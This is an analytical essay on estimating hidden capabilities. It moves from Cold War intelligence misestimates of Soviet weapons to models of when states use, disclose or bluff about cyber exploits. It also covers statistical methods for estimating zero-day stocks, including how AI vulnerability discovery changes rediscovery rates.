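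The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50. The majority's figure was also too high, since even its lower limit was more than twice the true number. But the majority's forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number, 91, fell within that range.

### Too many, then too few

The agencies expected far too many Soviet ICBMs, but at the same time far too few of the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union would want about 250 launchers for these shorter-range missiles, and it built 709. Garthoff blames a habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities. Moscow felt threatened by the forces around the Soviet border, which Washington considered a side issue.

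After 1961 the agencies began to underestimate ICBMs too. In October 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 launchers for mid-1970, and the true number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, still dissenting, expected no more than 900. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew public attention to these low forecasts in 1974. Satellites had made the counts of existing launchers accurate, but they could not show how many more the Soviet Union planned to build. The forecasters assumed that it would stop once it had enough missiles to deter an attack.

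These low forecasts helped produce another round of high ones. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate. Garthoff judges that nearly all of its criticisms proved wrong. Team B overestimated the future number of Backfires, a new Soviet bomber, by more than 100 per cent, and described a relentless military build-up just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of spending. It also found it ominous that nobody had any evidence of a Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound. If analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment in this way, they can never conclude that a capability doesn't exist.

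The table compares some of these estimates with what the Soviet Union actually had. The last column uses the middle of each range.

| Date of estimate | Subject | Estimate | Actual number | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | 150 at most | 5 times too high |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | Over 40 times too high |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 | 4.4 times too high |
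| 1960 | Shorter-range missile launchers | 250 | 709 | 2.8 times too low |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 | 1.1 times too high |
| October 1963 | ICBM launchers, mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 | 1.6 times too low |
| October 1964 | ICBM launchers, mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 | 2.5 times too low |
| 1976 (Team B) | Backfire bombers, 1984 | 500 | 235 | 2.1 times too high |

### Programmes that outsiders missed or imagined

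Agencies have also been wrong about whether a capability existed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. American aircraft had by then collected radioactive dust from the explosion, but the memorandum was written without taking it into account. Outsiders could detect the test within days, but they had not been able to tell how close it was during the years of preparation.

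The next error was an overestimate. In August 1950, Garthoff notes, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could already use against the United States. The Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected the truth, but the Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes,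 defected to Britain in 1989.

This case resembles state hacking more closely than the missile gap does. A missile site has a distinctive shape that a satellite can photograph, but a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, and an office where people write exploits looks like any other office. To learn what happens in the laboratory or the office, outsiders depend heavily on accidents and on insiders who talk.

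Western intelligence agencies made large errors about Iraq in both directions, first underestimating its weapons programmes and later overestimating them. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found a secret uranium enrichment programme much bigger than the agencies had realised. Part of it used giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War and that few analysts were looking for. In October 2002 the US agencies wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

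Much of the nuclear case in 2002 rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to import. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but Iraq wanted them for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that analysts made the error worse by asking how likely it was that Iraq was building a bomb, instead of comparing several possible uses of the tubes. The memory of 1991 probably also contributed. Iraq had hidden a large programme before, so a shortage of evidence could seem to confirm that it was hiding one again.

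Tetlock and Mellers describe how agencies tend to react to public blame: "Whatever you do next time, don't make the last mistake." The swings from 1949 to 1950, from the missile gap to the low forecasts of the 1960s, and from 1991 to 2002 fit this pattern, although they also had other causes. An agency that was recently blamed for missing something may now be too quick to raise the alarm. A forecaster who relies on its estimates should find out what its last famous error was.

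### A starting estimate and its margin

Miller's data give the most useful starting point for estimating whether a capability exists. Over the whole period, when the US agencies judged that a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, they were right in 57 of 83 cases (69 per cent). When they judged that it was not or would not, they were right in 99 of 116 (85 per cent). A forecaster who knows only a competent agency's judgement might therefore start with a probability of about 70 per cent if the agency said "yes" and about 15 per cent if it said "no".

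The first figure should be adjusted according to the reasons behind the "yes". In 1957 and 1958, when the agencies relied heavily on assumptions about what countries would want, 44 per cent of their "yes" judgments were right. From 1960 on, 84 per cent were. If the claim is only one official's quick judgment of "90 per cent", Friedman's results suggest starting just below 60 per cent. The 15 per cent for a "no" is probably too low, because a programme that nobody ever discovered would count as a correct "no".

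These figures also depend on how common the capability is. In 37 per cent of the judgments in Miller's sample, the country was seeking nuclear weapons or later did so. The agencies said "yes" in 77 per cent of those cases and in 21 per cent of the others. If equally skilled analysts were looking for a tool that only one state in ten has, their "yes" would be right only about 29 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent is much too high a starting estimate for a rare capability.

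The table of Soviet weapons suggests that estimates of quantities need a wide margin. A range from one-third of each estimate's midpoint to three times the midpoint would have included the true number in five of the eight cases. A range from one-fifth to five times the midpoint would have included it in seven. With the wider range, an estimate of 100 hidden items becomes 20 to 500. This margin may be too wide for routine work, because the eight cases include several notorious failures. It is too wide when there is good direct evidence, as in September 1961, or a better method, such as the serial numbers the Allies used to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. It may be too narrow for software, which can be copied without a factory.

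The margin of error around an estimate should not automatically be wider on one side. Analysts typically estimated too high when they had seen little and reasoned from what they thought an enemy wanted. They typically estimated too low when they had seen part of a programme, or when they expected its owner to stop at what they themselves would consider enough.

The accuracy of ordinary geopolitical forecasts is a poor reason to narrow these ranges. The Canadian analysts mostly forecast events that would be visible within a year, such as elections and wars, and they could often do well by predicting no change. An agency's hidden tools, however, can improve a great deal without any change that an outsider can see.

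Analysts of public events can learn from their mistakes, as intelligence agencies did once it became clear that Sweden and Japan were not building bombs, but forecasters of secret tools seldom get that chance.

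## When an owner uses, holds back or shows a capability

Outsiders seldom notice a hidden tool until somebody uses it, shows it or gives it away, and its owner usually decides whether and when that happens. If nobody has seen an exploit in five years, it may be that no agency holds it or that one is saving it for a war. To judge which is more likely, a forecaster must first estimate how often an owner would have used or revealed it in that time.

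In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) treated cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as versions of one problem. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it risks revealing it, so the owner must decide whether the current occasion is important enough. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, presumably because they have only watched the opponent when little was at stake. Better observation may even increase the potential for surprise and deception, probably because people who can see more rely more on what they see.

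### The stealth and persistence model

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this dilemma into a formula for cyber tools. It uses four quantities:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that a tool will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it unused.
- The discount, *w*, is the worth today of a gain of 1 next year.
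- The value, *V*, is what the tool is worth to its owner, counting all the gains it can be expected to bring.

Stealth in this sense depends partly on the target. A clumsy attack can have high stealth if the victim never installs security fixes.

The owner knows what is at stake today and how often higher stakes tend to come up, but not when they will. Using the tool when the stakes are *s* brings *s* now and leaves a chance *S* of still having a tool worth *V* next year, for a total of *s* + *wSV*. Waiting brings *wPV*. The owner should therefore use the tool when

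*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from exposure, which is the extra chance of losing the tool by using it, multiplied by what the tool would be worth next year.

*V* depends in turn on how often the owner acts. If the owner acts in a share *q* of years, and the average stakes in those years are *G*, then

*V* = *qG* / (1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*))

The owner can try each possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the highest *V*. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with *w* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.2. If *P* is 0.9, an owner who waits for stakes of 4 or more acts in half of all years, at average stakes of 5. *V* is then 2.5 / 0.505, or 4.95, the highest for any cut-off. The loss from exposure is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95, or 3.12, so the owner should use the tool at stakes of 4 but not at 3. If *P* is 0.5, the loss falls to 1.16 and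 the owner should act at stakes of 2 or more.

| Possible stakes | Persistence | Owner acts at | Share of years | *V* | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.9 | 4 or more | 1/2 | 4.95 | 3.12 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 2 or more | 5/6 | 4.30 | 1.16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.9 | 16 or more | 1/3 | 20.00 | 12.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.5 | 4 or more | 2/3 | 13.70 | 3.70 |

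The lower two rows use more uneven stakes, which Axelrod and Iliev consider closer to international politics, where a few events matter far more than the rest. With these stakes, the owner waits longer to use the capability. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

High stealth favours using a tool sooner, the opposite of high persistence. With *P* at 0.8 and the evenly spaced stakes, an owner whose tool has a stealth of 0.1 should wait for stakes of 3. If stealth is also 0.8, the tool is as likely to survive being used as being held back, so the owner should use it every year. The tools that outsiders catch in quiet years are therefore a biased sample. They tend to be tools that would soon have stopped working anyway or that their owners expected to use repeatedly. Durable tools that work only once are the most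 likely to be missing from the sample.

The exact cut-off is less reliable than the direction in which it moves. In the first row of the table, an owner who acted at 3 instead of 4 would lose less than 1 per cent of the tool's value, and one who waited for 5 would lose about 7 per cent. Even a perfectly rational owner has little reason to get the choice exactly right, so a forecaster might put the chance of use in a given year anywhere from one-third to two-thirds.

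### How well the model fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. They argue that Stuxnet had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days, and fairly good stealth, so its makers were right to use it as soon as possible. This argument fits the 2009 version better than the 2007 one, which used no Windows flaw. In 2012 Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with a program that reached 30,000 workstations. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggest haste, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show that it would respond to Stuxnet.

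China's army, by contrast, spied on foreign companies for years when little was at stake. It may have expected its tools to go out of date soon, or many of the victims not to notice them.

The fourth case does not fit. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped its exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need. China supplied 97 per cent of world rare earth exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early.

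None of this is a strong test of the model. Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after they knew what the owner had done, and they could explain the Chinese espionage by either low persistence or high stealth. When the timing still did not fit, they called it a mistake. The model is useful for working out whether a change in circumstances should make an owner more or less likely to use a capability, but nobody has shown that it predicts when a particular agency will act.

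### What faster discovery changes

Anything that helps other people find the same flaw lowers persistence. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in zero-days to do this. They cite browser flaws as an example of persistence close to 1. Other people independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of these flaws within three years.

AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws, now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that AI has raised the risk of several parties finding the same one. The team publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it to the software's maker, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If makers fix flaws by these deadlines, an agency that secretly holds one of them will lose the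 use of it sooner.

Stealth may fall as well. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before a fix was public. If a rumour is enough to find an exploit, one suspicious crash on a victim's computer may be enough too. Lower stealth alone would make owners more patient. But if persistence falls by the same amount, the tool loses value while the gap between the two stays the same, so owners become less patient. In the example with evenly spaced stakes, the owner of a tool with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.6 should act when the stakes are 3 or more. If persistence and stealth both drop by 0.4, the owner should act when the stakes are 2 or more.

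Faster discovery by others makes a hidden tool more likely to be used, and seen, in any one year. If outsiders notice half of all uses, the yearly chance of detection rises from 25 per cent in the first row of the table to 42 per cent in the second. A year without a sighting is then stronger evidence that the tool doesn't exist. But the chance that the owner ever uses the tool need not rise. It is 91 per cent in both rows, because the more impatient owner acts sooner but is also more likely to lose the tool in each year of waiting. Among tools that are ever used, the share first used in the first year is 55 per cent in the first row and 92 per cent in the second.

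A rise in sightings is therefore poor evidence that states hold more tools. An agency with 100 tools and a persistence of 0.9 would use 50 of them in a year, and so would an agency with 60 tools and a persistence of 0.5. The number of tools could rise or fall. Axelrod and Iliev thought that more searching would increase the supply of exploits and lower their price. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the supply could shrink if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws first.

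### Showing a capability to rivals

A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but keeps it secret. But revealing a capability can ruin it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and told nobody. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability it had lost.

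Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states sometimes have reason to do so in a long peacetime rivalry, where impressing the other side has political value. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond effectively.

Their earlier article gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting the Soviet military's command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The programme was valuable, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted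 Soviet radio calls to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. This revealed that the Americans were listening, but they had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence force was likely to resist an expensive change to its communications.

Under Axelrod and Iliev's formula, a smaller gain justifies exposing a capability if the adversary responds slowly or the owner has a substitute. A slow response keeps the gap between persistence and stealth small, and a substitute makes losing the capability less harmful.

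Most exploits are close to the CANOPY WING end of the range, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it. A state that wants credit for its cyber power will therefore usually prefer to hint at what it can do without showing how. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked while allegedly feeding it false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends showing rivals a missile's range but keeping its technical data secret.

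Capabilities on public display are likely to be ones their owners can replace or rivals cannot easily counter. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, described US policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

### The US process for disclosing software flaws

A government that finds a flaw can also tell the software's maker. This protects the government's own citizens and companies, but the government soon loses the use of its exploit. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the US National Security Agency's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because those flaws were so dangerous.

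The US government decides whether to disclose or keep software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the agencies' competing interests). An agency that finds a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a board of intelligence, military and civilian agencies. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, what harm they could do with it and what the government would lose by disclosing it. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, disclosure is the normal outcome, and the board meets every year to reconsider the flaws it has kept. The charter allows exceptions, for example when an agency obtained a flaw under a secrecy agreement with a company or a foreign government.

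Faster discovery strengthens the case for disclosure in one respect, because a kept flaw is worth less and a rival is more likely to have it too. But the maker might also soon have found the flaw without help. Healey and Daniel think the process must change to handle the many flaws that AI is about to uncover. The government has also started a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate how software flaws are handled. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that its promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

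When a government discloses flaws, it shows that it can find at least those. They are a poor guide to the flaws it keeps, because agencies keep the ones they value most. A forecaster also can't assume that the share disclosed will stay the same. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), a critic said "This is policy not law" and that any administration could change the policy "with the stroke of a pen".

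### Owners who are not of one mind

Governments divide up knowledge of their secret capabilities, but all these accounts treat the owner as one person who knows what it has and weighs the drawbacks. Green and Long describe how the US military restricts each of its most secret programmes to a short list of people. Some senior defence officials can see all the Defense Department's programmes but not necessarily those of the intelligence agencies. Even in classified war games, organisers may tell players only that a secret capability exists and will work, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust".

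A commander who has never heard of a tool cannot ask for it, however high the stakes. Real owners may therefore leave tools unused more often than the formula implies. If an owner doesn't use a tool in a crisis, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the tool than it would be if one well-informed person were in charge.

An owner divided into separate agencies can also act too soon. Suppose two agencies hold the same exploit, with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.2, and one of them uses it in half of all years. If the other agency waits a year, its chance of still having a working exploit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. If its own stealth is still 0.2, it should use the exploit at stakes of 2 instead of 4. The first agency then has the same reason to hurry. Allies who share tools face a similar problem, so a forecaster should ask how many organisations hold a tool as well as which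 state they belong to.

### Bluffs

Owners also claim capabilities they do not have, as Khrushchev did during the missile gap. Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and can gain by misrepresenting it. A bluff can also make a rival waste money. Mahnken describes in *Selective Disclosure* how revealing just enough about a weapon can make competitors spend on defences against something they only partly understand.

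Even real equipment can mislead observers. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas in plain view on deck, while American ships kept better missiles inside the hull and looked weaker. Holmes also points out that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly, or not at all, because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. An agency can therefore truthfully say that it has a tool and still be wrong about what the tool can do.

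A boast is evidence of a capability only to the extent that an owner who has it would be more likely to boast than one who doesn't. Either can easily make the claim. A demonstration under conditions the owner doesn't control is much harder to fake, but an owner's refusal to give one proves little, because a bluffer would refuse and so would an owner whose exploit could easily be fixed once others saw it.

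## Estimating the unseen stock from what surfaces

Outsiders rarely see an agency's whole arsenal at once. One tool turns up on a victim's network, another in a security company's report, and the forecaster wants to know how many more there are. Statisticians have two standard ways to estimate a total from a partial sample, one using serial numbers and the other using the overlap between two separate searches.

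### Serial numbers

Suppose an army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its enemy captures *k* of them at random. If the highest captured number is *m*, the best estimate of the total, as Lee and Miller show in *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, is

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

If the highest serial number among *k* captured tanks is *m*, there must be at least *m* tanks. The captured numbers are about *m*/*k* apart on average, so there is probably a gap of about that size above the highest one. This gives an estimate of *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives an example with 15 captured tanks, the highest numbered 242. The formula gives 242 + 16 − 1, or 257, and the true total is 271. Doubling the average of the captured numbers gives only 237, which must be too low because one of the captured tanks is number 242.

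A modest sample narrows the range quickly. If the army in this example had more than 293 tanks, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance that the highest serial number in a random sample of 15 was 242 or lower. With only one captured tank, the same test rules out only totals more than 20 times that tank's serial number.

Lee and Miller give a version for numbering that may not start at 1. It uses the spread *s* between the lowest and highest captured numbers: *N* = *s*(1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1. In the example, *s* is 239 and the estimate is 272, which is closer to the truth by luck.

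In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared their results with German records.

| Month | Tanks a month, from serial numbers | Tanks a month, conventional intelligence | True production |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
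| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional figures, which American and British intelligence shared in August 1942, were 4.5 to 8 times too high. Ruggles and Brodie recall that analysts could find a report to support almost any output for any factory, so they fell back on whatever figure seemed reasonable.

The formula was hard to apply to whole tanks because German makers used separate bands of chassis numbers and left parts of many bands empty, so the analysts had to estimate the size of the gaps. Components were often easier. Before the Normandy landings, the Western Allies had two examples of a new tank, the Panther, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. Each tyre carried the number of its mould. On one tank, about 20 tyres came from the same maker and the highest mould number was 77, so the analysts estimated that the maker had about 80 moulds,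 which is also the formula's result. British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. From this they estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

The method failed when the sample left something out. Estimates of assault guns for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 per cent too low because the teams who recorded markings in the field had neglected these vehicles in favour of tanks. The first estimate of V-2 production was at least 670 rockets, when Germany had made 1,900, because the early test rockets had their own series of numbers and none had landed in England or Belgium. Every large error in Ruggles and Brodie's chart comparing their estimates with German records was an underestimate.

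Analysts counted components and inferred that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. The factories had probably finished no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly. Similarly, the number of software flaws that an agency has bought is a poor guide to how many working exploits it has.

Few exploits have serial numbers, and Lee and Miller note that many companies now use formulas to disguise their serial numbers. So for software, a forecaster usually needs the other method.

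### Two searches and their overlap

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of all the fish that they caught the first time. This is called capture–recapture, and it works for software flaws too. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws and another finds *n*₂, the estimated total is

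*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / overlap

Suppose two teams search the same program separately. The first finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, including 6 that the first also found. The first team therefore found 12 per cent of the second team's list. If it also found 12 per cent of all the flaws in the program, there are 60 / 0.12, or 500. The two teams have found 104 different flaws, so about 396 remain undiscovered.

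An overlap of only 6 depends heavily on chance, and any total from about 250 to about 1,300 could plausibly have produced it.

A more serious problem is that searchers tend to look in the same places. Suppose that 100 of the 500 flaws are easy to find and 400 are hard. The first team finds 50 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 40 easy ones and 10 hard ones. The totals are still 60 and 50, but the teams should now have about 20 flaws in common, so the formula gives about 150 instead of 500.

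In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models real changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a known flaw, so capture–recapture can be checked against the true total. Of the 265 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 and the older GPT-5.6 sol found 148, including 144 that both found. From these counts, capture–recapture estimates a total of 208. The two models found 206 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about two, but they missed 59.

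Two models from one company are an especially poor choice of searchers, but using all eight models, from five companies, did not solve the problem. If their successes had been independent, the chance that all eight would miss even one flaw would have been small, but they all missed 23. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether these flaws were simply hard to find, whether the models had learned from the same data, or whether the AI judge that graded the answers had been too strict. Strict grading can't be the whole explanation, because a more elaborate and expensive search procedure from Anthropic finished 22 of the 23 cases and found six of the missing flaws.

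People and AI models are a less similar pair. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 ordinary bugs, most of them unrelated to security, that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. They asked AI models to search the code as it stood at the start of that period. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported about 2,774 bugs in each run. A second run repeated about 57 per cent of them, which implies a total of about 4,900. But each run found only 7.6 per cent of the bugs that the maintainers fixed, which implies a total of about 36,500.

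The lower figure is too low because the same model looks for the same kinds of bug each time. The higher one is probably too high, because some of the model's reports were wrong and because models and maintainers partly specialise. Models found more faulty arithmetic, and maintainers fixed more cases where a program failed to handle a type of input it was meant to accept. When two searchers specialise in different things, their finds overlap less than chance would predict, which inflates the estimated total. Comparing a spy agency that hunts for flaws in routers with a company that hunts for flaws in browsers could inflate an estimate in the same way.

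There may be no fixed total to estimate. Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs fit a model with a stable core of bugs that keep turning up and an endless supply of rare ones. It is therefore better to estimate how many flaws a stated amount of searching would find than how many exist.

### The older studies of rediscovery

Rediscovery is the overlap between a secret stock and what everyone else finds. In 2017 two studies measured it and reached very different answers.

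Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private stock of exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, their report for the RAND Corporation. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the stock held 207 exploits, developed between 2002 and 2016 by a research group that sold to governments and others. The flaws they exploited survived 6.9 years on average before somebody disclosed or removed them. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only about 6 per cent of such a stock in a year.

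Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent. They studied more than 4,000 reported flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software. Many people hunt for flaws in these programs and report them to the maker, whose records show when two people have found the same one. The RAND exploits came from a group that had good reason to choose flaws nobody else would find. RAND's lower rate is probably the better guide to an agency's most valued tools in those years, and the higher rate to flaws in heavily searched products.

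The estimated total depends heavily on the choice of rate. Suppose outsiders publish 1,000 serious flaws in a product in a year. If those include 6 per cent of an agency's secret flaws, and the agency's flaws are typical, the product has about 17,000 serious flaws. If they include 17.5 per cent, it has about 5,700.

An exploit can also stop working without anyone rediscovering the flaw. An average life of 6.9 years means an owner loses roughly 14 per cent of its stock each year, more than twice the RAND rediscovery rate. Software makers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they update their code, according to Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

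The average life gives a third way to estimate a stock. If an agency adds exploits at a steady rate, its stock will eventually equal the number added each year times their average life. An agency that adds 20 a year will hold about 140 if they last 6.9 years and 40 if they last two. A forecaster who knows roughly how many exploits an agency buys or develops each year can therefore estimate its stock without seeing any of it.

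### What AI has changed

Both studies predate AI models that can search code on their own. In 2026 the maintainers of widely used free software began receiving reports of the same flaw from several finders at once. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to fix it. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, thought people reported "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. etn.se's *New problem* adds that the maintainer of HAProxy, which spreads web traffic across servers, had seen the same flaw reported several days in a row.

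These are impressions, and one participant disagreed. ROI AI (2026) had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of that project's reports were duplicates, 12 in a row without one would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Either the duplicate rate varies widely between projects, or the maintainers had not yet replied.

Even where the maintainers are right, a third is not the new yearly rate for secret exploits, because the people who send in these reports are searching the same code in the same months, often with similar models. An agency's stock also includes flaws its staff found by other means, and these may be much harder for a model to find.

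If two agencies search for flaws with the same AI model, they will probably share most of the obvious ones and few of the obscure ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran identical AI scans five times. Of the flaws a model found that the security company Snyk's own scanner had also found, 85 per cent appeared in all five runs. Only 14 per cent of the models' other reports did, and some of those may have been false alarms.

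Cheap models can find much of what stronger systems find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheap models on flaws that AI had already discovered. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs did, and spreading the runs across different models found even more. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported weaker results on six flaws linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

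Both experiments gave the models the file that contained the flaw, so they overstate how easily an outsider would find it in a large program. But newer models find more flaws. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. The next generation of models may therefore find flaws that the current one misses, and an agency could lose many exploits soon after a strong model comes out.

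It makes sense to use separate rediscovery rates for flaws that are easy and hard to find, rather than one rate for a whole stock. Suppose an agency holds 100 exploits, and outsiders with AI find 40 per cent a year of the easier half and 5 per cent a year of the harder half. In the first year they find 22 or 23. After three years about 54 are left, four-fifths of them from the harder half, and outsiders then find only 12 per cent of the remaining stock in a year, just over half the first-year rate. A falling rediscovery rate may therefore mean that most of the easy flaws have been found, even if the searchers are no worse.

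### From a yearly count to a range

The most useful public count of zero-days in use comes from Google. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days disclosed in 2025 that attackers had exploited before a fix was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google's first counts for 2024 and 2023 were 75 and 98, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), so the 2025 figure will probably rise a little too.

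There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). These totals include flaws that attackers exploited only after a fix was out, and Google's researchers attribute the rise to faster attacks of that kind "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

A forecaster estimates the true number of exploited zero-days by dividing the observed count by the share that outsiders detect. Nobody knows this share, so it is better to try several values. The last column of the table assumes that owners use half of their zero-days in a year, which is also a guess.

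| Assumed share detected | Zero-days in use in 2025 | Zero-days held |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 150 | 300 |
| 40 per cent | 225 | 450 |
| 20 per cent | 450 | 900 |
| 10 per cent | 900 | 1,800 |

The same steps give a rough range for China. Google could say who was behind only 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Charrier and colleagues link at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups. If those groups were responsible for the same share of the other 48, they used about 21 of the 90. If 20 to 60 per cent of the zero-days they used were detected, they used between 36 and 107 in all.

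Assuming that outsiders detect the same share of zero-days in every kind of target can mislead. Only 14 of the 90 zero-days were in edge devices, such as the routers and security appliances that connect a company to the internet. Most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions, and Charrier and colleagues think the figure is too low. If outsiders detect half of the zero-days used on other products and 15 per cent of those used on edge devices, the total is about 245. If they detect only 5 per cent of those used on edge devices, the total is about 430. The estimate depends mostly on the products where detection is worst, so better information about those products is the most valuable.

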